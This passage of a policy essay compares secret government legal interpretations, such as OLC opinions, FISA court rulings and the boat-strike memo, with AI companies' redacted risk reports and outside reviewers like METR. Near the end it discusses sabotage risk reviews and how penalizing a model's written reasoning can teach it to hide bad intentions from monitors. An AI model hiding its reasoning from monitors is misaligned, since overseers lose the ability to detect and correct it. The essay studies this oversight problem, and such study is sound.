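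The working law doctrine has a large gap, which the digital rights group EFF encountered in *EFF v. Department of Justice* (2014). For years, the FBI had obtained telephone records informally, without the legal process normally required. In January 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general disclosed that OLC had just advised the FBI that it could lawfully get some records this way. EFF requested the opinion, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the government withhold it. The court reasoned that OLC could tell the FBI what was lawful but had no authority to make the FBI's policy, and that the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own.

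The ruling is coherent, but it has the odd effect of letting an opinion that expands an agency's powers stay secret as long as the agency doesn't openly adopt it, even though the agency now knows it has those powers. OpenAI could make a similar argument. Its Safety Advisory Group "recommends" while its leadership makes the final decisions, so the company could describe the group's reading of a threshold as mere advice. A disclosure rule for companies would do better to cover any interpretation a company acts on, including when it decides to leave a model's safeguards unchanged.

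In *Campaign for Accountability v. Department of Justice*, a watchdog group tried to make the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) publish its binding opinions automatically. OLC replied that the duty to publish never applies to it because everything it writes is legal advice. Just Security's article on the case, which presented the plaintiff's lawyers' side, argued that OLC describes its opinions as advisory in court and treats them as binding everywhere else. In 2020 the district court let a narrower claim about opinions that settle disputes between agencies go forward. These opinions are the hardest to describe as mere advice, because the agency that loses the dispute has to comply.

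### Relying on a secret opinion in public

Officials tend to cite OLC when someone questions whether they are acting legally, and this has led to the release of some opinions they wanted to keep secret. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that OLC had concluded that local police could arrest people for civil immigration violations. His department then cited the opinion repeatedly but refused to release it. In *National Council of La Raza v. Department of Justice* (2005), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ordered its release. The court reasoned that the department had adopted OLC's reasoning as its own and could not rely on the opinion publicly to justify its policy while withholding it as privileged.

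The same court went further in *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014). In 2010 Barron had written an opinion on whether the government could kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom it considered a leader of Al Qaeda's branch there. A drone strike killed him in September 2011. Senior officials defended such killings in speeches without releasing the opinion. In February 2013, NBC News obtained a 16-page white paper that the Justice Department had written to explain the legal argument to members of Congress, and the department officially released it soon afterwards. The court ruled that the legal analysis was no longer secret, given the officials' statements and the white paper together. It published the opinion in June 2014 but blacked out the intelligence about al-Awlaki and other operational details.

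The *Times* case shows that reasons and evidence can be separated even in an opinion about killing a particular person. It also shows how slow litigation is, since the opinion came out almost three years after the strike.

Watzel argues that courts should not treat a public explanation as giving up the secrecy of the advice behind it, because otherwise officials would stop explaining themselves. The worry is reasonable, but there is little sign of this happening. Officials need OLC's authority to reassure Congress, soldiers and the public, so they keep citing secret opinions despite losing these cases.

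Companies also cite findings they keep secret. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI cited its Safety Advisory Group, asking people to trust a finding they could not read. No court would order OpenAI to publish the finding because it had cited it publicly, but a company could adopt a policy of publishing the findings it cites, and journalists could ask for the reasoning whenever a spokesperson cites the company's safety committee.

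### White papers and other summaries

The al-Awlaki white paper was a fairly good summary. The Second Circuit found that it closely followed the opinion's analysis, though it left out one of the criminal laws Barron had considered. Nobody outside the government could have known how accurate it was until both documents were public. Other summaries have been much worse.

In 1989 William Barr, then head of OLC, refused to give Congress the office's opinion on whether the FBI could seize suspects in foreign countries without those countries' consent. He offered a 13-page summary of its principal conclusions instead. The full opinion became public a few years later. In 2019 the law professor Ryan Goodman compared the two texts and found that Barr had omitted some of the most contentious conclusions, including that the president could override the United Nations Charter's ban on using force in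 other countries.

The Justice Department's 2006 white paper on warrantless surveillance misled readers in a different way. It defended the program mainly by arguing that Congress had implicitly approved it when it authorized force against Al Qaeda. OLC had not settled on that argument until 2004. For its first two and a half years, the program rested on Yoo's much bolder claim that Congress could not restrict such surveillance at all. The white paper also covered only the interception of messages, which the president had already admitted, and left out the bulk collection of telephone and internet records that was going on under the same program.

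People who write a summary decide which conclusions are the main ones, and they usually have an interest in that choice. Even without bad intentions, they tend to leave out doubts and qualifications. In the Astra system card, OpenAI's summary presented a precaution about biology as a finding. Readers could catch this because the same document included the longer text.

### The boat-strike memo

The most recent test began on September 2, 2025, when US forces started attacking small boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. A year later, strikes there and in the Pacific had killed 234 people, according to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026). OLC completed a memo on the strikes' legality on September 5, three days after the first strike. Watzel says that OLC had given the advice at a meeting several weeks earlier and that the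 memo recorded and explained it.

CNN reported the memo's existence in October 2025. Officials then cited it to defend the strikes and let members of Congress read it. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026), a brief for two civil liberties groups that sued for the memo, collects what the members reported. Representative Jim Himes described a document of 48 or 49 pages that treats the campaign as an armed conflict with drug cartels. He pointed out that under the Geneva Conventions, an armed conflict requires violence too serious for the police to handle and opponents organized like an army. Senator Tim Kaine said the memo misquoted documents from the time of the Constitution's drafting and let the president wage war alone.

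Experts on the law of war disputed the armed-conflict theory using only such accounts. But nobody outside the government could check whether Kaine was right about the misquotation, or see what evidence the memo gives that cartels resemble armies. The criticism did not stop the strikes. By the brief's count, the strikes had killed 185 people by the end of April 2026, and the toll kept rising.

The government gave several grounds for withholding the whole memo. Judge Engelmayer ruled on them in September 2026 and explained his ruling the following month in *Opinion & Order* (2026).

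| Ground for withholding the memo | The government's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before a decision | OLC was advising on military action that the president had not yet ordered | This fails, because the Defense Department treated the memo as its working law |
| Lawyer and client | White House lawyers sought the advice in confidence | This fails for the same reason |
| Presidential communications | The president's advisers asked for the memo to help him decide | This covered the memo when OLC wrote it, but the government may have lost the protection by passing the memo around |
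| Classified information | The memo contains secret facts | He concentrated on the other grounds and left this one open |

The plaintiffs argued that the memo was working law, pointing to officials who had cited it in public. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) replied that legal advice was only one of many inputs to the decision, and that the acting attorney general had discussed the memo only because a senator asked about it. Engelmayer found compelling evidence that the Defense Department had adopted the memo.

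The presidential privilege may still defeat the plaintiffs, because it can protect a whole document, including a final one. Engelmayer ordered the government to tell him privately who had seen the memo and why. The privilege would hold if the memo had stayed among the president's close advisers, but it might not if the government had also used the memo to instruct the military. According to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), he wrote that a commander does not become a presidential adviser by needing to know the limits of his authority. But he noted that commanders could follow the memo without seeing it, if someone passed on its conclusions.

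This test gives the government a perverse incentive to hide a memo even from the officers who carry it out, because the fewer people see it, the better the government's chance of keeping it from everyone else. An AI company would have the same incentive under a rule that required it to publish only the interpretations it circulated among its staff.

The government asked Engelmayer to withdraw his order, and on October 27 he called its arguments baseless. The government submitted another declaration in November. ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists filings up to November 18 and includes no ruling on whether the public may read the memo.

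### Publication without a lawsuit

Outsiders often don't know what to sue for, though the plaintiffs in the boat-strike case did. Just Security recounts that an earlier lawsuit revealed, more or less by accident, almost a dozen OLC opinions that the office had never acknowledged.

Lists of titles address this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, sued the government on behalf of historians and others and settled in 2021. The Knight Institute reports that OLC then released more than 500 old opinions and an index of all its unclassified ones from 1945 to early 1994. OLC later released the titles of classified opinions from 1974 to 2021. Many concerned predictable subjects such as Cold War surveillance, but others dealt with immigration from Mexico, tear gas and presidential succession. A historian of immigration who had never thought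 to look for classified legal opinions can now request them by title, and OLC must consider each request and justify what it blacks out.

Readers learn almost nothing from an opinion's title about how OLC answered the question. Still, an index turns many deep secrets into shallow ones with very little downside, if the office doesn't redact the index too. POGO examined lists of 535 unclassified opinions from January 1998 to March 2017 and found that OLC had removed the titles and dates of 215, about 40%. The redactions were not very careful. OLC seems to have already published some of the opinions whose titles it removed. At least one short memo, approving the president's January 2017 order restricting foreign travel, did not appear on the list in readable form, although OLC had given it to *The New York Times* a month before POGO asked for the list.

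OLC's public database contained 323 opinions from that period, at most about 60% of those on the lists. OLC points to such voluntary publication as evidence of its openness. Just Security objects that the office could publish opinions that limit the government's power and hold back those that expand it, and that without a complete index nobody can tell whether it does. Senator Charles Grassley complained in 2012 that OLC sometimes supported a weak argument in a published opinion by citing earlier opinions that were still secret, so readers couldn't see that those were weak too.

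OLC lets some bold opinions become public. In April 2026 it concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official records, was unconstitutional. The American Historical Association and the Freedom of the Press Foundation were among those who sued, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On May 20, a judge found the act likely constitutional and ordered most of the president's staff to comply with it, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, and a case about records is easier to bring than one about a military campaign. But opponents of this opinion got a court to examine its conclusion within two months, while opponents of the boat-strike memo spent more than a year trying to get a copy.

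Several proposals would have taken the choice away from OLC. A 2008 bill by Senator Patrick Leahy would have required the Justice Department to report OLC's opinions to Congress. A later bill, which passed the House but not the Senate, would have stopped the office from withholding controlling interpretations of law as privileged advice, while still letting it protect national security and personal privacy. The law already requires the attorney general to tell Congress when the department stops enforcing a statute because it considers the statute unconstitutional. But OLC can often reach much the same result by reading the statute narrowly, as it did with "severe", and the attorney general does not have to report that under this law.

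With automatic reporting, outsiders would not have to guess whether an opinion exists, and secrecy would not depend on how much officials say in public. But reports could still arrive too late if the deadline runs from the wrong event. If the government had been obliged to report each written opinion on the day OLC signed it, the boat-strike memo would have been due three days after the first deaths, although officials had received the advice weeks earlier. Anthropic's 30-day promise has a similar weakness because it depends on the company's own determination. A company that wanted outsiders to hear in time would start the reporting period when it first gives a model work that depends on whether the model crosses a threshold, even if nobody has written down a determination.

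## What disclosure of surveillance court rulings achieved

Congress has never required OLC to publish its opinions routinely, but since 2015 it has required the government to publish important rulings of the surveillance court, FISC. The officials who publish them belong to the same government that asked for the rulings, so their record is evidence of how mandatory disclosure works when the organization with the secrets decides what to black out.

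### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) attributes this partly to a Senate committee's finding that federal agencies had spied on Americans for their political views. The Chief Justice chooses eleven federal judges for the court, and one judge usually handles each application. Only the government appears, and the target doesn't learn of the case. A communications company that receives an order can contest it, and a separate Court of Review hears appeals.

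Police also get search warrants without the suspect present, but a suspect who goes on trial can challenge the search there. The comparison with warrants was fair while the FISC decided only whether a particular target was probably working for a foreign power. After September 11, 2001, Goitein recounts, the court began to approve whole surveillance programs and set their legal terms. A mistake in such a ruling affects everyone the program covers, and there may never be a trial where someone could point it out.

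Between 1979 and 2012 the government made about 34,000 applications to the surveillance court, which refused eleven. The court was less pliant than these figures make it look. Its presiding judge told Congress that over three months in 2013, the judges' questions led to substantive changes in about a quarter of applications. But the judges negotiated only with the government, so they had to think of the other side's objections themselves.

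### The meaning of "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized investigation. In 2006 the government asked the surveillance court for nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. These records list who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government argued that the collection contained relevant records and that analysts needed all of it to trace terrorists' contacts.

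Courts sometimes accept reasoning of this kind. In a lawsuit over a defective car, a judge might order the manufacturer to hand over every complaint about that model, even though most will be useless. But the dispute over the car limits what the judge can order. The government's argument had no such limit, since the country's bank records or hotel bookings might also contain traces of terrorists.

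The court approved the request in May 2006 but wrote no opinion on what "relevant" meant until August 2013. In the meantime, more than a dozen judges renewed the program, roughly every 90 days. Their approvals are weak evidence that the reading was sound, because each judge heard only from the government and could point to earlier approvals. A company committee that gives one model after another the same rating can build up a similar record without anyone testing the interpretation behind it.

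The court did enforce the program's own limits. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been checking each day's records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. For several months, Judge Reggie Walton made the agency get the court's approval for individual searches. So the secret court could correct a violation that the government reported, but Walton left the reading of "relevant" in place.

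### After the leak

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The order required Verizon Business to hand over its customers' call records every day but did not explain why the law allowed this. Even so, it gave those customers proof that the government was collecting their records. Earlier lawsuits had failed for lack of such proof. In February of that year, for example, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon Business customer, sued within a week of the order's publication. The government published its legal theory in August and the court's first opinion on the subject in September.

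In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read classified files, concluded by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorize the program. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the majority thought that calling them all relevant left the word without any limit. The law also provided for the FBI, not the NSA, to receive the records.

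Any good lawyer could have made these points once the order and the government's theory were public. The board's other main finding depended on secret files. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone-records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, although officials had been claiming that surveillance had helped stop dozens of plots.

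In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington found the program probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later a federal judge in New York found it lawful. In May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled in the ACLU's case that section 215 did not authorize the program, and called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government had argued that Congress accepted the FISC's reading when it renewed the law in 2010 and 2011. The court answered that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that many of its members, and the entire public, knew nothing about.

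Within a month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215 and required the government to request records using a specific term, such as a phone number. The act allowed six months for the change, and the FISC let the old program continue during that time despite the Second Circuit's ruling.

The FISC's judges never conceded that they had misread "relevant". Disclosure led to a correction because it let other people decide the question. If a company publishes its interpretation of a risk threshold but nobody outside its safety committee can change it, disclosure will probably achieve less.

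### The rules of 2015 and 2024

The USA FREEDOM Act also set up a procedure for publishing the court's rulings. The government must first decide whether a ruling contains a significant interpretation of the law. If it does, the Director of National Intelligence reviews the ruling with the attorney general and publishes as much of it as practicable, redacting where necessary. If they conclude that even a redacted version cannot be published for national security reasons, the attorney general must publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation and, where security permits, of the context in which it arose. The summary must state that the attorney general wrote it and that it is not part of the court's opinion.

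That last requirement is sensible, because William Barr's summary of the OLC opinion on seizing suspects abroad misled Congress. Readers at least know that an interested party chose what to include in the summary, but they still have no original to compare it with.

The 2015 act set no deadline, but in April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act gave the government 180 days. The 2024 act also allowed some congressional leaders to attend the court's hearings.

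Most of the rulings published since then concern section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target, under procedures the FISC approved each year. The government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on these messages (Michigan Public, 2026). The agencies also end up with Americans' messages to and from the targets, which they can search without a warrant.

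The release dates given by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) and in its later announcements show how the deadline has worked.

| Section 702 ruling | Issued | Published | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to procedures after the 2024 act | September 2024 | May 2, 2025 | At least 214 |
| Refusal to approve collection on drug trafficking | February 20, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | 180 |
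| Approval of a revised version | April 9, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | 132 |
| Yearly approval for 2025 | March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
| Yearly approval for 2026 | March 17, 2026 | Not published by December 4, 2026 | At least 262 |

In 2025 the government seems to have timed its releases to the deadline, publishing one ruling on the last permitted day and another two days before it. Each approval lasts a year, so the public could not read the 2025 approval until about half of its term had passed. Before the 2024 act, rulings could stay secret much longer. Goitein found in 2016 that 25 to 30 rulings from 2003 to 2013 were still classified, although the attorney general had deemed them significant.

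### Outside lawyers with security clearance

Congress also tried to give the government an opponent in court. The 2015 act created a panel of at least five amici curiae ("friends of the court"), outside experts eligible for security clearance. When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an amicus unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. Since 2024 it must also appoint one for the yearly review of section 702, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. An amicus who loses can't appeal, though the court can refer a question to the Court of Review.

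The court appoints amici in only a small share of its cases, and the amici lost some of the early ones. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search section 702 data for information about Americans in ordinary criminal investigations. The judge disagreed but ordered the FBI to report when agents reviewed Americans' messages found through these searches. In 2016 the Court of Review rejected another amicus's objection to collecting the digits people dial after a call connects.

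Amici had more success in 2018. Congress had just required agencies to record each search for an American, but the FBI's proposed procedures did not distinguish those searches from others. The amici argued that this broke the law, and the FISC largely agreed. According to Lawfare, the FBI submitted revised procedures, but the FISC found that several parts still did not comply with the law and the Constitution, and the Court of Review upheld that ruling. The FBI then had to start keeping the records.

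An amicus can dispute the meaning of a law more easily than the government's facts. In 2016 and 2017, the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, four times. The Justice Department's inspector general, who could compare the applications with the FBI's files, later found 17 significant errors and omissions. An amicus who had read only the applications would probably have missed most of them.

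### A redaction that hid the point

Under section 702, the government could send orders only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024 this meant phone companies, email and cloud storage providers, and other communications companies with access to people's messages. One company told the FISC that some of its services did not fit the definition. The court agreed in 2022, and the Court of Review upheld its ruling in 2023. ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023) announced redacted versions of both rulings that August.

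Readers could follow some of the legal reasoning but could not see what the company did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the government redacted even the court's changes to the order. Lawyers at ZwillGen (2023) could tell that the court had examined the company's services one by one. A writer for the national security blog emptywheel worked out that there were at least two categories of service and that the company seemed to dispute only one. The writer guessed that the dispute might concern encryption.

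In April 2024, when Congress was about to change the definition to undo the rulings, *The New York Times* reported that they were about data centers for cloud computing. Congress could have added data centers to the list, but this would have confirmed what the government had redacted. According to a letter from the Brennan Center (2024) and more than 20 other organizations, the administration proposed much broader wording to conceal the type of company.

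The new definition covers any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store messages, except homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Almost every business has phones, computers or a wifi router, so the signatories thought the NSA could demand help from nearly all of them.

The administration promised in writing to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the case, and a statement in the Congressional Record (2024) describes Congress as having the same intention. But the administration's promise does not bind its successors. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, admitted that the provision "could have been drafted better" and later backed an amendment to narrow it. Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, objected that the type of company was still classified, so the public could not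 tell from the amendment whom the law covered. A bill to narrow the definition was still before Congress in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

The government had a real reason for secrecy at first, because the rulings showed foreign targets where section 702 did not reach. That reason weakened considerably once Congress closed the gap. Warner had also mentioned data centers on the Senate floor while describing the case, and the signatories pointed out that any foreign target who would change behavior on hearing this had already heard it.

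Officials can often redact the facts of a case and leave the rule readable. Here, though, the type of company was part of the rule, because the courts were deciding which businesses the law covered. With the type redacted, readers could not judge whether the courts had read the definition correctly. An AI company could make the same mistake in good faith. If Larkfield published its reading of "hardened" but removed every example of a system that did or did not qualify, outsiders would have no way to apply it.

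### Searches that nobody counted

Publication worked better when the government did not redact the facts. Under the 2024 act, FBI agents had to record their reasons for searching section 702 data for an American and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that let agents search the data without recording a reason or getting approval. The FISC described the tool in its March 2025 opinion, which ODNI (2025) released in September.

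The FBI had already switched the tool off by then, so publication did not stop the violation, but it showed that the FBI's published statistics were unreliable. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Nobody had counted the searches made with the tool, so the reported 95% fall between 2022 and 2024 may not reflect the real change. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes that the true number for 2024 is probably unknowable.

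The 2025 figure may have the same flaw. The court reportedly found in its ruling of March 17, 2026, that the FBI had been using another such tool and that the NSA and the CIA had similar ones. The government has kept this ruling secret, although Congress spent much of the year debating whether to renew section 702.

The Justice Department gave Congress a classified copy of the surveillance court's ruling in April. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it by May 15. The administration ignored the request, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*). In June, Wyden (2026) urged senators to read a classified letter about the ruling before they voted. Lawmakers could therefore find out what the court had said, but could not discuss it with constituents.

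Michigan Public reported that Congress passed two short extensions of section 702, the second for 45 days. Congress then let the law lapse on June 12. Collection continues because existing court orders remain in force until they expire. The secret ruling therefore accompanies the approval that keeps the program running. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that this approval will last until March 17, 2027.

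Newspapers had described the ruling in April, but it is unclear how much their coverage contributed to the lapse. Sledge attributes the collapse in Democratic support mainly to President Trump's choice of a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead ODNI temporarily.

*Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government missed the September 13 deadline for publishing the ruling. Even if the government had met it, the ruling would have come out three months after the law lapsed. A 180-day deadline is not tied to when people need the information. Congress could instead have required publication before any vote to renew the law. The equivalent for a company would be to publish its interpretation of a threshold before the model it affects goes into use.

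Wyden told the Senate in April that several administrations had relied on another secret interpretation of section 702, one that directly affects Americans' privacy (Congressional Record, 2026). Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) found that some journalists had mistaken that interpretation for the March ruling. The public knew that both existed, but knew too little about either to tell them apart.

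### The search for a right of access

Outsiders have few ways to enforce a deadline once it has been missed. The ACLU tried for years to establish that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read the FISC's significant rulings, much like its right to attend criminal trials. In 2016 the ACLU asked the court to release those issued between September 2001 and the passage of the USA FREEDOM Act.

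The FISC ruled by six votes to five in 2017 that the ACLU could bring such a request, and the Court of Review agreed in 2018. But in 2020 both courts concluded that they had no jurisdiction over the claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the matter was important enough for the Court to hear and that, on the government's view, no court in the country could decide whether the right existed.

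The Supreme Court's refusal left the underlying question open, but people who want a surveillance court ruling released now mostly depend on the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the March 2026 ruling in October and sued on November 24 after ODNI failed to respond. The act lets agencies withhold properly classified records, and the approval in that ruling expires less than four months after EPIC sued. The groups seeking OLC's boat-strike memo have already been in dispute with the government for longer than that.

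### Which reforms exposed errors

The people who discovered an error were often not the ones who made it public.

| Error | Who noticed it | How the public learned of it | What followed publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broad reading of "relevant" | None of the judges who approved it in secret | A leak in 2013 | An appeals court rejected the reading, and Congress banned bulk collection |
| The NSA's use of unapproved phone numbers | The Justice Department, by January 2009 | Rulings released in 2013, after the leak | Evidence for critics, though the court had already acted |
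| The FBI's failure to record searches for Americans | The court and its amici in 2018 | Rulings released in 2019 | Evidence for the debate over stricter FBI rules |
| The FBI's filtering tool | Justice Department overseers in 2024 | A ruling released in 2025 | Doubts about the FBI's statistics |
| Similar tools at three agencies | The court in 2026, according to press reports | Press reports | A dispute over the ruling's release, with the ruling still secret |

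In the cases about records and searches, people with access to the agencies' files or procedures found the problem, and they had usually acted before the public heard of it. But everyone who approved the reading of "relevant" had full access, and outsiders were needed to get it overturned. Publishing an interpretation can therefore expose a mistake that insiders share. An organization also needs people who can check its records and must report what they find.

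Publishing the court's opinions revealed more than any other reform, provided that the government did not redact what the agencies had done. Cleared amici helped in at least one important case, where the court gave them a specific question and the procedures to examine. The search statistics and the redacted service-provider rulings mostly revealed little, because the government left uncounted searches out of the statistics and removed the type of company from the rulings. If the government considers the March 2026 ruling too sensitive to release even with redactions, the rule requiring a summary should apply, but public accounts of the dispute up to early December mention no summary.

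## Redacted risk reports and outside reviewers

The surveillance court's amici can read files that the public can't, and argue with the government about them. AI companies have begun to use outside reviewers in a similar way. A company publishes a report on the risks of its models, with sensitive passages removed and each redaction marked. It gives the full text to an outside organization, which publishes its opinion of the report and the redactions. Readers see part of the evidence and have to rely on the reviewer for the rest. The fullest public record of this arrangement comes from Anthropic, whose risk reports METR has reviewed since 2025.

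### Anthropic's rules

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose each one and try to give a brief reason for it. The reasons it lists are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, but it allows for others and warns that its explanations will often be "very high-level". In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix and its title, so its entry in the table of contents is just "Appendix redacted". Readers can tell that something is missing, as they could from OLC's lists of opinions with the titles blacked out, but they don't know what to ask about.

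Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions are so significant that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that significant.

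The threshold condition makes the rule much weaker than it looks, because a review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic decides that a model crossed the threshold. If Anthropic mistakenly decides that a model did not cross it, no review is required, even though that is the finding that most needs published reasons. GovAI also criticized the conditions as narrow and wrote that for now Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

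Anthropic says it is treating such reviews as an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for them. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with reviewers would encourage people to set up such organizations. In April 2026, Anthropic partly addressed the criticism by letting the Trust request a review of any Risk Report, including one with a "not crossed" finding, although the policy allows that review to stay private.

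Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people working on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

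The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic withholds only what it legally can't share or must keep back to protect its legal rights, though it can divide the sections among several reviewers. The reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size. Otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

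### One memo published in three ways

A reviewer can catch some mistakes that readers of a redacted report would miss, but readers can catch many mistakes themselves if the company publishes the right parts. Suppose Larkfield's safety committee has to decide whether a new model, Kestrel, can break into many hardened systems without human help. It writes this memo:

> We tested Kestrel on 20 hardened systems, including the Orbin 4 router and the Palisade mail server. Four of the systems were offline throughout, and we counted them as failures. We stopped each attempt after two hours. Kestrel broke into nine of the 20 systems (45%) without human help. Since "many" means more than half, Kestrel has not crossed the threshold.

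Larkfield could publish its decision in any of these forms.

| Form | What Larkfield publishes |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Kestrel has not crossed our cybersecurity threshold." |
| Company summary | "We tested Kestrel on a wide range of hardened systems. It broke into fewer than half of them without human help, so it has not crossed our cybersecurity threshold." |
| Redacted text | The whole memo except for two cuts. A note in place of the product names gives the reason "public safety: unfixed flaws". A note in place of "two hours" gives the reason "intellectual property: test settings". |

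The committee made a serious mistake by counting the offline systems, because Kestrel had no chance to break into them. Without them, Kestrel succeeded on 9 of 16 systems, or 56%, and crossed the threshold by Larkfield's own rule, although "more than half" is a debatable reading of "many". The two-hour limit may also have been too short if the earlier model, Heron, needed four hours for many of its break-ins. An engineer could also have recorded one successful break-in as a failure.

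| Error | Can readers catch it from the verdict? | From the summary? | From the redacted text? | Can a reviewer with the full memo catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting offline systems as failures | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping the attempts too early | No | No | They can ask about the settings, but can't judge them | Yes |
| Reading "many" as more than half | No | They can guess at it | Yes | Yes |
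| Recording a success as a failure | No | No | No | Not without the test records |

Larkfield could write the summary in good faith and still omit the offline systems, because whoever summarized the memo would have no reason to mention them if the committee saw nothing wrong with counting them. The redacted text is more useful because it still contains the details the committee thought unimportant.

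Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to apply four tests to redactions, and a reviewer could apply them to Larkfield's memo.

| Test | Question | Answer for the Kestrel memo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the company cut, and how much? | Two short details, about the targets and the test settings |
| Justification | Does the reviewer agree with the stated reasons? | Yes for the product names, but a time limit is hardly intellectual property |
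| Balance | Do the cuts strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's? | Yes for the names, no for the time limit |
| Materiality | Does any cut bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company? | Yes, because the reviewer thinks the attempts were too short |

The reviewer could keep the limit itself secret but still tell the public that the tests probably ended too early and that Larkfield had redacted the relevant detail. Readers would then know that the redaction affected the verdict.

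### METR's pilot review

Anthropic had METR try out the four tests in 2025, before writing them into its policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage, defined as acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low.

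METR also found that the redactions were fairly small and the reasons given for them were accurate. Most of the redacted material was about how Anthropic trained its models and how one generation differed from the next. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment were estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and some details about Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these but recommended that the public version describe what they covered, and Anthropic added the descriptions.

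METR learned more by questioning Anthropic than by checking the redactions. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if they penalize suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

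An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had since improved its report.

METR had limited means of checking what Anthropic told it. It could not verify the computing estimates. It wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees who hadn't seen them believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is a weak safeguard against a company that wants to mislead its reviewer. METR also could not publish the answers for anyone else to check.

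### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redacted passages. Anthropic had labeled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety.

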